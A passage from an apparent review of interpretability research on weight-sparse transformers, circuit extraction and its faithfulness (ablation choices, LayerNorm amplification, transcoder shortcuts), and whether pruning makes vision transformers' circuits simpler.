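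The second premise, about the meaning of individual units, has weaker support than the third. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a public viewer for one of the models, with a warning that the work is not fully validated. One hidden unit in that model is most strongly positive for the Python keyword "for" and most strongly negative for the function "sorted". In the toy example, two features shared a unit in much the same way.

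Limiting activations may make units clearer than limiting weights does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer be active for any token. A language model described what activated each hidden unit, then used the description to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for units in one with the same width. Guessing would score 50%. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each unit in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original ones. The superposition argument predicts this mixing under compression, and here it appeared in a model of real text.

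### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains one behaviour, and a weight that has an obvious role in it may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore asked whether single weights have a simple role across everything the model reads. For each weight in a random sample, they did the following:

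1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where this changes the model's predictions most.
2. Show those places to a language model and have it write short Python functions that say when the weight matters. They collected 100 functions for each weight.
3. Test the functions by removing the weight and restoring it only in certain places.

The test produces two numbers. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without the weight. Let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight works only where function *f* says it matters, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only in the other places. Then

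$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

Recovery is the share of a weight's benefit regained by restoring the weight only in the places the function picks out. Inverse is the share regained by restoring it everywhere else instead. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it in the chosen places lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it in the other places lowers the loss only to 2.3409, inverse is 0.1.

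Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a description to have recovery of at least 0.75 and inverse of at most 0.25, and they reject functions that pick out more than half of all positions. Without the inverse test, a function could score well by labeling almost every position as one where the weight matters.

They applied this to two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, and to two dense models, one from Drori and the small public model Pythia-70m. A description can also pass by luck on one sample of text, so they tested the weights on ten separate samples. The strictest count includes only weights whose scores pass on new text and are reliably better than those of an uninterpretable weight.

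| Test | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| One check on new text | 17% to 35% | 5% to 9% |
| Reliable over repeated samples | 15.0% and 9.6% | 1.5% and 0.4% |

One version of the paper's abstract gives a third range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Like the figures in the first row, it appears to include descriptions that would fail the stricter test. The size of the result depends heavily on the test, but sparse models do better on all of them, and the relative difference grows as the test gets stricter. About half of the apparent differences between weights in Pythia-70m came from the choice of text sample, while 85% to 90% of the differences in the sparse models were stable.

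By the strictest count, 85% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 90% in the other still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all weights in a sparse model are interpretable, because weights at zero need no explanation. This is true, but the percentage is not very helpful because adding more zeros would raise it.

Some of the unexplained weights may have simple roles that the method cannot express, because its functions can use only a few neighbouring tokens. Most of the successful functions just check for a particular token. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, far below what a random function would get. The score rose to 0.83, a passing score, when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens. The choice of language model also changed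 the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more descriptions. The sparse models had higher rates with all four language models tested.

The successful descriptions of weights can be more precise than a unit's label. One hidden unit in Gao and colleagues' model detects numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights respond to one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which someone looking only at the unit's activation would miss. But these descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

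### Why nobody trains large models this way

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the parts that multiply dense blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Nonzero weights scattered around a matrix do not form dense blocks, so the fast parts spend most of their operations on zeros. Letting connections return adds more computation, because training has to calculate slopes for all the weights, including those at zero.

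Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help somewhat, but they don't think sparse models of this kind can ever be as efficient as dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a drawback that they "put up with because it makes the circuits really clean".

Gao and colleagues have also not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and more computation may not remove this limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists it as a challenge. LLaMA-2-7B would be near the limit even with 99% of its weights set to zero. Gao and colleagues would eventually like to explain a whole model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but they acknowledge that the circuits for complex behaviour could be enormous and that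 some behaviour may have no simple description.

### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two models to correspond layer by layer, with a bridge before each attention block and each block of hidden units. Each bridge is a pair of translators, one that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that does the reverse.

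Training encourages accurate translations and mixed runs whose output matches the dense model's. In a mixed run, one model computes the early layers, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model computes the rest. There are too many possible mixtures to train on all of them, so each run switches models only once.

To test the bridges, the researchers returned to quotation marks. One channel in the sparse model recorded whether the opening mark was single or double. They gave the sparse model text with a double opening mark, worked out how the channel would change if the mark were single, translated this change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test used a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while", which end in a colon, from other lines.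 This also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

These are promising results for two behaviours in a four-layer model, with channels the researchers selected by hand. They show that the translated change can control the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model normally reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse one. A bridge could map to a useful direction in the dense model's activations even if the two models compute the answer differently.

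Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model from scratch. They replace a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

This puts new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs, and each new unit has few connections on either side. They did this for all 48 attention and hidden-unit matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, then finetuned the nonzero weights. The resulting model had about 26.8 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.44. They also trained a model of the same size with Gao and colleagues' method, which reached a loss of 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text.

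On two of four tasks, the two approaches gave circuits of similar quality. On the others, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse barely harmed its performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. This conflicts with what Gao and colleagues found in their own models, but Yan and colleagues set only 68% of the weights to zero, compared with up to 99.9% in the original work, and did not make the activations sparse. They also chose the circuits by ranking units by their estimated effect, a kind of selection that had done much worse than learned switches.

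## Whether a small circuit is what the model computes

Gao and colleagues search for a few nodes that can do a task when the rest of the model is neutralised. The argument's fourth premise is that the intact model relies on those nodes and uses them in the same way. Drori found small, readable circuits in sparse models for which this premise was false.

### Sufficient, necessary and faithful

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task by itself. It is necessary if the model fails at the task without it. It is faithful if its parts do the same job in the isolated circuit as in the full model. Researchers can test sufficiency and necessity by looking only at the model's answers, but to test faithfulness they also need to examine how the model arrives at them.

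A simplified version of one of Drori's circuits is sufficient and necessary but not faithful. The model reads a text such as "when leo ran to the beach" and has to continue it with "he" or "she". One value node in an attention head is +1 at a male name, −1 at a female name and 0 at every other token. The head's other value nodes carry information about other words. To keep that information out, the full model's queries and keys direct 90% of the attention to the name. The circuit contains only the value node for names. It has no queries or keys, so every token gets an equal share of attention. For texts of ten tokens, the value node then contributes:

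| | Leo only | Mia only | Leo first, then Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.85 |
| Circuit alone | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Model without the circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive number favours "he" and a negative one "she". (The last column assumes that the full model gives 90% of its attention to the first name and 5% to the second.)

When the text contains one name, the circuit gives the right pronoun, and removing the circuit leaves the head with no information about gender. But the full model finds the name by attending to it, while the circuit averages over the whole text. The average works only because the other value nodes have been ablated. Someone who studied only the circuit would wrongly predict that the model cannot choose a pronoun when the text mentions both Leo and Mia.

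Necessity is harder to establish than it seems, because removing almost any large set of parts makes a model worse. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare removing a circuit with removing randomly chosen parts of the same number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random parts} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

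Suppose the model's accuracy is 90% when intact, 65% without the random parts, and 20% without the circuit. The necessity is then (65 − 20)/90, or 0.5. Comparing 20% with 90% directly would overstate the circuit's importance.

A component can also appear unnecessary even though the intact model relies on it. Some models have backup components that take over when the main ones stop working, so removing only the main ones may do little harm. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find the backups.

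### Drori's tests of sparse circuits

Drori trained four two-layer language models, one dense and three weight-sparse, on a collection of simple stories. He then used a search much like Gao and colleagues' to extract circuits for three tasks. The first was to choose between "he" and "she". The second was to complete texts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", where the correct pronoun matches the name that appears first. The third was to decide whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

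The main result of the original work mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The comparison is rough because the models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, but Drori set the activations of removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The "he" or "she" task needed about ten nodes this way, compared with about 100 under mean ablation. This change matters for everything that follows, and in hindsight Drori thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits.

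His first test was a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The model presumably already distinguished male names from female ones, so the search only had to connect that distinction to two arbitrary words. Even so, it found a compact circuit for a behaviour that there is no reason to think the model had learned. The real task needed a third as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring.

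The nonsense circuit could pass because the search compared its answers with those Drori specified, not with the model's own. In experiments on vision transformers, Zhang trains each circuit to reproduce the full model's decisions, including the wrong ones. Otherwise, the search rewards a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.

Drori also compared activations in the isolated circuits with activations in the full model. In one circuit for "he" and "she", the attention head spread its attention evenly, as in the simplified example, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Several nodes also changed their roles:

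| Node | In the isolated circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, "him" or "her" | Negative for female names | Positive for male names |
| Second layer, "him" or "her" | At the last token, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Second layer, punctuation | Negative for questions, near zero otherwise | Does not tell questions from statements at the last token |

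The first change is fairly mild, since the node carries information about gender either way. The other two are serious because a reader would label one node "gender of the first name" and the other "question", and both labels would be wrong for the model that people use.

The last test was about new inputs. In the texts that Drori used to find the "him" or "her" circuits, one name was always male and the other female. Two rules fit all of these texts, but they disagree when both names have the same gender:

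| Text | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| leo … mia urged | him | him |
| leo … peter urged | him | her |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. These circuits used the second rule, which fitted the examples just as well but was not the main rule the full model used.

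Similar failures occur with other ways of simplifying a model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman and colleagues, 2024), which Gao and colleagues cite, found that a simplified version can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data.

Drori concludes that the search is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. He also cites earlier work in which removing parts of a network with random weights was enough to make it perform well on vision tasks. He distinguishes these networks from lottery tickets, which are trained after selection. If selection alone can produce an ability in an untrained network, finding a circuit with that ability is weak evidence that the original network had it.

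It is less clear how far this undermines the circuits that Gao and colleagues explained. Their models were larger, and they used mean ablation. One commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Gao and colleagues also checked parts of their explanations in the full model, and their bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted the model's mistakes on unusual inputs. Drori's results show that the search can produce misleading circuits, but they do not show how often this happens or whether Gao and colleagues' circuits are misleading.

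### How removing nodes can strengthen the rest

Part of the problem comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales a list of activations to a standard overall size before the next calculation. Leaving out some details, it divides each activation $x_i$ by the scale *s* of the whole list:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\text{average of } x_i^2}$$

Suppose the scale in the full model is 10 and one component has an activation of 1. Dividing by the scale gives 0.1. If ablation removes most of the other activations and the scale falls to 2, the same division gives 0.5. The component now has five times as much influence on the next layer, although its own activation hasn't changed. In the pronoun example, the circuit's signal was 0.1 and the full model's was 0.9, so a ninefold fall in scale would account for the whole difference.

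A full model might have 50 nodes that each push the answer slightly in the right direction. If 45 of them are removed, LayerNorm can amplify the remaining five enough to produce the answer on their own. Explaining the answer by those five nodes would then overstate their role, since all 50 normally contribute. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) credits Rushing and Nanda with identifying this amplification as a form of self-repair. The same paper notes that the amplification also makes gradient-based importance estimates too low, because they include the compensation.

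Zhang prevents the amplification with a clamp, which stops the scale from falling below its value in the full model on the same input:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\max(s_{\text{full}},\, s)}$$

In the example, the larger of 10 and 2 is 10, so the component still comes out as 0.1. Drori instead tried freezing the scale at its value in the full model. The two methods differ only when ablation raises the scale. If the scale rose to 20, the frozen version would still divide by 10, while the clamped version would divide by 20.

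Freezing the scale made Drori's circuits much larger at the same loss, so much of their small size had come from amplification. Freezing did not reliably make the circuits faithful. On texts with two names of the same gender, circuits from one sparse model became more accurate, but circuits from a narrower one became less accurate. Drori warns that this difference could be luck, because all 100 runs for each model used the same search settings.

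The clamp also matters for comparing models. Zhang measured how well circuits agreed with their own models' decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Model | With the clamp | Without the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

Without the clamp, agreement falls much further for the dense model than for the sparsest ones. A comparison that ignored LayerNorm could therefore make pruned models' circuits look smaller for a reason unrelated to how the models make decisions.

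Rescaling accounts for only part of the compensation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scales in GPT-2 small fixed, the known backup components kept about 81% of the extra effect they gain when the main components are missing.

Removing nodes can also stop them from canceling each other out. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for "he" and another subtracts 3. If a search keeps the first but removes the second, its circuit gets a strong signal for "he" that never reaches the full model's output. A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar results with a different method, and suggested that such cancellations can produce almost any outcome in a large enough network.

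Gao and colleagues respond to this worry by arguing that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a model into unnatural states should harm its performance much more often than it helps. This is convincing for nodes removed at random. However, a search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that work, so it would tend to find the rare cases where ablation helps.

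### One behaviour, several circuits

Drori's 77 runs used the same model, task and settings, yet their circuits behaved very differently on new inputs. Li and Subramani found a more basic disagreement, in larger, dense language models, between two popular methods for estimating which parts matter, EAP-IG and RelP. They measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

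For attention heads and whole blocks of hidden units, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. If each circuit had 100 parts, they would share about 37. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, which would be about 72 shared parts out of 100. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

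Li and Subramani also asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter from one example to the next, and whether it is specific to its task. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, take the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance.
2. Put a part in the task's circuit if it appears for at least half of the examples.
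3. Measure consistency as the share of each example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit.
4. Measure specificity by removing circuits. Take the accuracy that a task loses without its own circuit, and subtract the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

The result depended on the size of the parts:

| | Heads and whole blocks | Single hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
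| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large parts were stable, but under EAP-IG, removing the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much as that one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole blocks of hidden units and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. These look like general-purpose parts, which would be found necessary for almost any task without explaining how the model does it.

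Circuits made of single hidden units, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but few of the same units mattered from one example to the next. Sparse autoencoder features, which are supposed to separate the meanings that units mix, gave much the same result in a preliminary test on one model.

These results do not transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Li and Subramani studied dense models and ranked parts by estimated importance. But the search in sparse models uses the same switches for every example of a task, so it imposes consistency across examples instead of testing for it. The finished circuit does not show whether some of its nodes matter for only a few examples.

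The circuit a search finds also depends on how researchers neutralise the rest of the model. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such experiments often differ. Suppose the task is to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

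Another common method swaps in activations from a paired text with the opposite answer. Gao and colleagues avoided it because it gave incomplete circuits. In their variable-tracking task, both texts in a pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations left the name intact and the method missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Two circuits can therefore differ without either being wrong, because the methods used to find them test different things.

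### Explanations that skip steps

An explanation can match a model on every possible input and still be unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate part of a model using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to later layers. Researchers use these features to trace circuits in models too dense to read directly.

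The paper reports that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit with several steps by a sum of one-step circuits. For example, suppose a model has four on-off inputs and answers yes if A differs from B and C also differs from D. It first checks each pair, then combines the two results. A transcoder could instead have one feature for each of the four input patterns that deserve a yes:

| Pattern | A | B | C | D |
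|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up these four features gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, but nothing in the transcoder represents "A differs from B". The shortcut also has fewer active features, with an average of 0.25 per input. The two-step version averages 1.25, because it has one feature for each comparison and one for the answer. A penalty on active features therefore favours the shortcut, which leaves out how the model works.

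According to the paper, widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this kind of rewriting. There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer transcoders sometimes imply a very different circuit from cross-layer ones. Searches for small circuits have a similar weakness, since they also reward producing the right output with the fewest parts.

Tests on new inputs cannot detect a shortcut that always gives the right answer. Lange illustrated this in an online discussion with two imagined systems that multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. No multiplication problem would distinguish them, so faithfulness is a stronger requirement than giving the same answers on unfamiliar data.

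Comparing intermediate results is a stricter test. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, suggests that two sorting algorithms would probably be the same if their memory had to match after every step. But it also presents constructed cases in which a transcoder matches the model in this way and still computes something differently. In these cases, the model returns the absolute value of each input. If the training data repeated one list of inputs many times, a transcoder might use fewer active features by recognising that list and returning a memorised answer.

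### Tests for an explanation

One of the strictest standards is causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Gao and colleagues describe it, if two activations of a node have the same meaning under an explanation, exchanging them should not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, setting it to any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance either. Mean ablation tests only the node's average value. If a node averages 0 but ranges from −5 to 5, setting it to 0 might leave the answer unchanged while setting it to 5 reverses it.

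Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. In early experiments, even the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is broadly the right approach but may be too strict.

The commenter who described cancellation proposed a compromise. One search would choose which nodes to keep, and an opposing search would then choose which of the others to ablate and which to leave running, to maximize the loss. A circuit that depended on removing one half of a pair that cancels out would fail when the opposing search restored that half. The opposing search would have to make the same choice for every example in a batch, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples.

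Less demanding tests can each catch a particular mistake:

| Test | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Run the same search on a nonsense version of the task | The search can build a circuit for almost anything |
| Compare the circuit's answers with the model's, including the wrong ones | The circuit is better at the task than the model |
| Clamp or freeze the scale in every LayerNorm | A few amplified nodes do the work of many |
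| Repeat the search from other random starts and with other methods | The circuit is one of several that fit |
| Compare each node's activations in the circuit and the full model | A label is true only in the isolated circuit |
| Predict the full model's answers on new kinds of input | The circuit follows a different rule that fits the examples |
| Change an intermediate result in the full model and predict the effect | The explanation skips a step |
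| Remove the circuit, then compare with removing random parts and other tasks' circuits | The circuit consists of parts that every task needs |

Another test is whether a circuit includes the nodes that matter most individually. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. However, the missing nodes were often active on nearly everything and had no apparent meaning. He suspects that they mainly keep other activations in their usual range, much as a bias does. If so, an explanation could reasonably leave them out.

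## Whether ordinary pruning makes decisions simpler

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Ordinary pruning needs far less because it starts from an already trained model. If it also produced smaller circuits, pruning and some finetuning would be enough to simplify a network's decisions. One reason to expect smaller circuits is an older finding that pruning divides a network's weights into partly separate groups.

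### Separate groups in the weights

A network's weights are modular if its units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, measured this with the normalised cut. An algorithm divides the units into *k* groups, and the cut adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group:

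$$\text{cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights between group *i* and the rest of the network. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the same sum over the weights attached to the group's units. A weight inside the group counts twice in the volume because both its ends are in the group. A lower cut means a more modular network.

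Suppose units A and B feed units C and D, and the groups are A with C and B with D:

| | A–C | B–D | A–D | B–C | Share leaving each group | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Uneven weights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Uneven weights, pruned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Pruning lowers the cut here, but it would tend to do so in any network, since a graph with few connections is easier to divide. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each pruned network with 320 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, including the zeros, so that the sparsity stayed the same.

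They trained small networks with four hidden layers on three image datasets and removed 90% of the weights. They also tried training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. The table shows how many networks had a lower cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

| Images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
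| CIFAR-10, in grey | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The effect is real in most of these settings, but small. For networks trained on clothing without dropout, the average cut was 1.88, against 1.99 for the shuffled copies. With four groups, 47% of a typical group's connection weight went outside the group, compared with 50% for the shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues describe the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Two later papers have superseded this one. Zhang summarises one of them as finding the effect of pruning in fully connected networks but not in small convolutional ones.

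In another experiment, they trained networks to memorise random labels for images of pure noise. All ten networks that succeeded were more modular than their shuffled copies, with the same average cut as the clothing networks. Noise with random labels contains no sleeves or collars for a group to detect, so modular weights can evidently arise without any subtask that a person would recognise.

### Separate weights and separate jobs

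The cut measures structural modularity, which depends only on the connections. Functional modularity, where different groups of neurons do different jobs, matters more for interpretation. A network could have two groups that share no connections but both help to recognise every class. Its weights would be perfectly modular, but explaining one decision would still require understanding both groups.

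In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of functional modularity in ordinary image classifiers. They split the units into groups using either the weights or the correlations between activations, then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as important if switching it off reduced accuracy, and as coherent if its units responded to similar features.

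The groups were unusually important more often than expected by chance, though not always more important on average. They were also reliably more coherent than random groups, except when the feature was the class label, so the results provide no evidence that the network uses different groups of units to decide about different classes.

Zhang cites other cases where networks had one kind of modularity without the other. Convolutional networks trained to have separable weights got smaller circuits for each class, but their groups were no more specialised by class. In toy networks with modules built in, the modules specialised only when there were extremely few connections between them.

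### Circuits before and after pruning

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang measured both the weights and the circuits of pruned vision transformers. Most experiments used DeiT-III, and a smaller set repeated the comparisons on a related model, DeiT-B. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, choosing them either by magnitude or with Wanda, which also uses the size of each weight's input. Zhang then retrained the pruned models for two passes over the training images, either on the correct labels or to imitate the dense model's predictions (distillation).

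Zhang's modularity gap is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The gap was 0.27 in the dense model. After pruning with Wanda and finetuning on labels, it was 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning alone left it at 0.27.

Most of the increase comes from which weights are missing. When Zhang shuffled only the remaining weights among their existing positions, the gap at 70% fell from 0.54 to 0.33. The gap is again modest in absolute terms. Zhang used 12 groups in each block of hidden units, so a gap of 1.03 means that the share of connection weight leaving an average group was about nine percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. About two-fifths of the groups in the pruned models were tiny, together containing at most 1.5% of the units.

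To test whether decisions also became simpler, Zhang extracted a circuit from every model for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions about whether a photograph belonged to the class. A node was a hidden unit, an attention head's query, key or value, or one of the numbers passed between these parts, and there were 74,160 nodes in all. The search used mean ablation and the LayerNorm clamp, which keeps a few nodes from doing the work of many.

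A circuit can also be smaller because it copies its model's decisions less faithfully. Zhang therefore found the least faithful circuit that any of the models had for a class, and trimmed the other models' circuits until they were no more faithful. For alligators, this reduced the dense model's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

| Model | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of nodes | Difference from dense, in points (95% interval) | Classes with a smaller circuit than dense |
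|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | | |
| Wanda 70%, distilled | 0.55 | 15.6% | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) | 30 of 100 |
| Wanda 70%, labels | 0.54 | 15.8% | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) | 31 of 100 |
| Wanda 90%, distilled | 1.03 | 15.9% | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) | 35 of 100 |
| Wanda 90%, labels | 1.03 | 15.8% | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) | 32 of 100 |

None of the pruned models had smaller circuits on average. In DeiT-B, circuits were 1.57 points larger than the dense model's after Wanda pruning to 70% and finetuning on labels. Magnitude pruning to 70% increased circuit size by more, 2.12 points.

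Although pruning created a division in the weights, it did not separate the circuits for different classes either. In the dense model, 2.66% of the nodes appeared in at least 90% of the circuits, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. Relative to circuit size, the number of these shared nodes stayed about the same at 70% sparsity and grew by roughly a tenth at 90%.

These circuits are all far too big to read. A circuit with 15% of the 74,160 nodes has about 11,000, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing a string had 12. Zhang notes that trimming overstates the absolute sizes. A search with a stronger penalty on nodes reduced the dense circuits to 7.5%, which is still more than 5,000 nodes.

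### Why counting weights gives the opposite answer

The same circuits look much simpler when measured in weights. At 70% sparsity they contain about a third as many weights as the dense model's circuits, and at 90% about a ninth as many. The arithmetic shows where the reduction comes from:

| | Dense | Wanda 70%, labels | Wanda 90%, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left in the model, per 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
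| Share of these in an average circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Weights in the circuit | 228 | 73 | 25 |
| Reduction | | 3.1 times | 9.2 times |

If a circuit lost weights at the same rate as the rest of the model, the reductions would be 3.3 and 10 times. The actual reductions are slightly smaller, so the circuits kept a little more than their share of the weights. Nearly any set of nodes, even a random one, would look simpler by this count after pruning.

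Someone tracing a circuit by hand would still benefit from fewer connections at each node. But in the circuits at 90% sparsity, they would have to trace around two million connections between as many nodes as before. For these models, the third premise holds only if "parts" means weights, and then only because the whole network has fewer weights.

### Putting the weights back

Drori found that a search can produce a circuit that the model does not actually use. The size of such a circuit would reveal little about how the model makes decisions. Zhang used the damage from pruning as an independent check on the circuits. If a circuit contains what the model needs to recognise alligators, the weights that pruning removed from that circuit should account for most of the damage to the model's ability to recognise them.

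Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% in one step without any recovery. For each class, the experiment then went as follows:

1. Measure how far the model's average log-probability for the correct class has fallen on photographs of that class.
2. Restore the original values of removed weights whose two ends both lie in the class's dense circuit. On average this was 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks.
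3. Measure how much of the fall this reverses.
4. Start again from the pruned model and restore the same number of weights elsewhere.

Across all classes, restoring each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total damage from Wanda and 81% of the total damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring weights from other classes' circuits, weights between random nodes, or weights outside the circuit with the same layers and similar pruning scores reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and Zhang brought it back to 92% by restoring the alligator circuit.

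Five other methods chose weights by scoring their importance on images of the class. The best of them reversed 65% of the damage from Wanda pruning, while a fresh sample of the same size from the circuit reversed 95%. In DeiT-B, the class's own circuit reversed 80% of the damage, and other classes' circuits reversed at most 37%.

This is good evidence that the dense circuits contain connections their classes depend on, which few other circuit studies have tested in this way. It is weaker evidence of how the model uses those connections, because a circuit could include all the right weights and still work differently in isolation. Nobody has described in words what any of these circuits computes. Zhang tested only the dense circuits, so the result does not directly validate the pruned models' circuits.

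### The effect of finetuning alone

Comparing a pruned and finetuned model only with the original mixes the effects of pruning and finetuning. Zhang separated them by giving an unpruned copy the same finetuning on labels.

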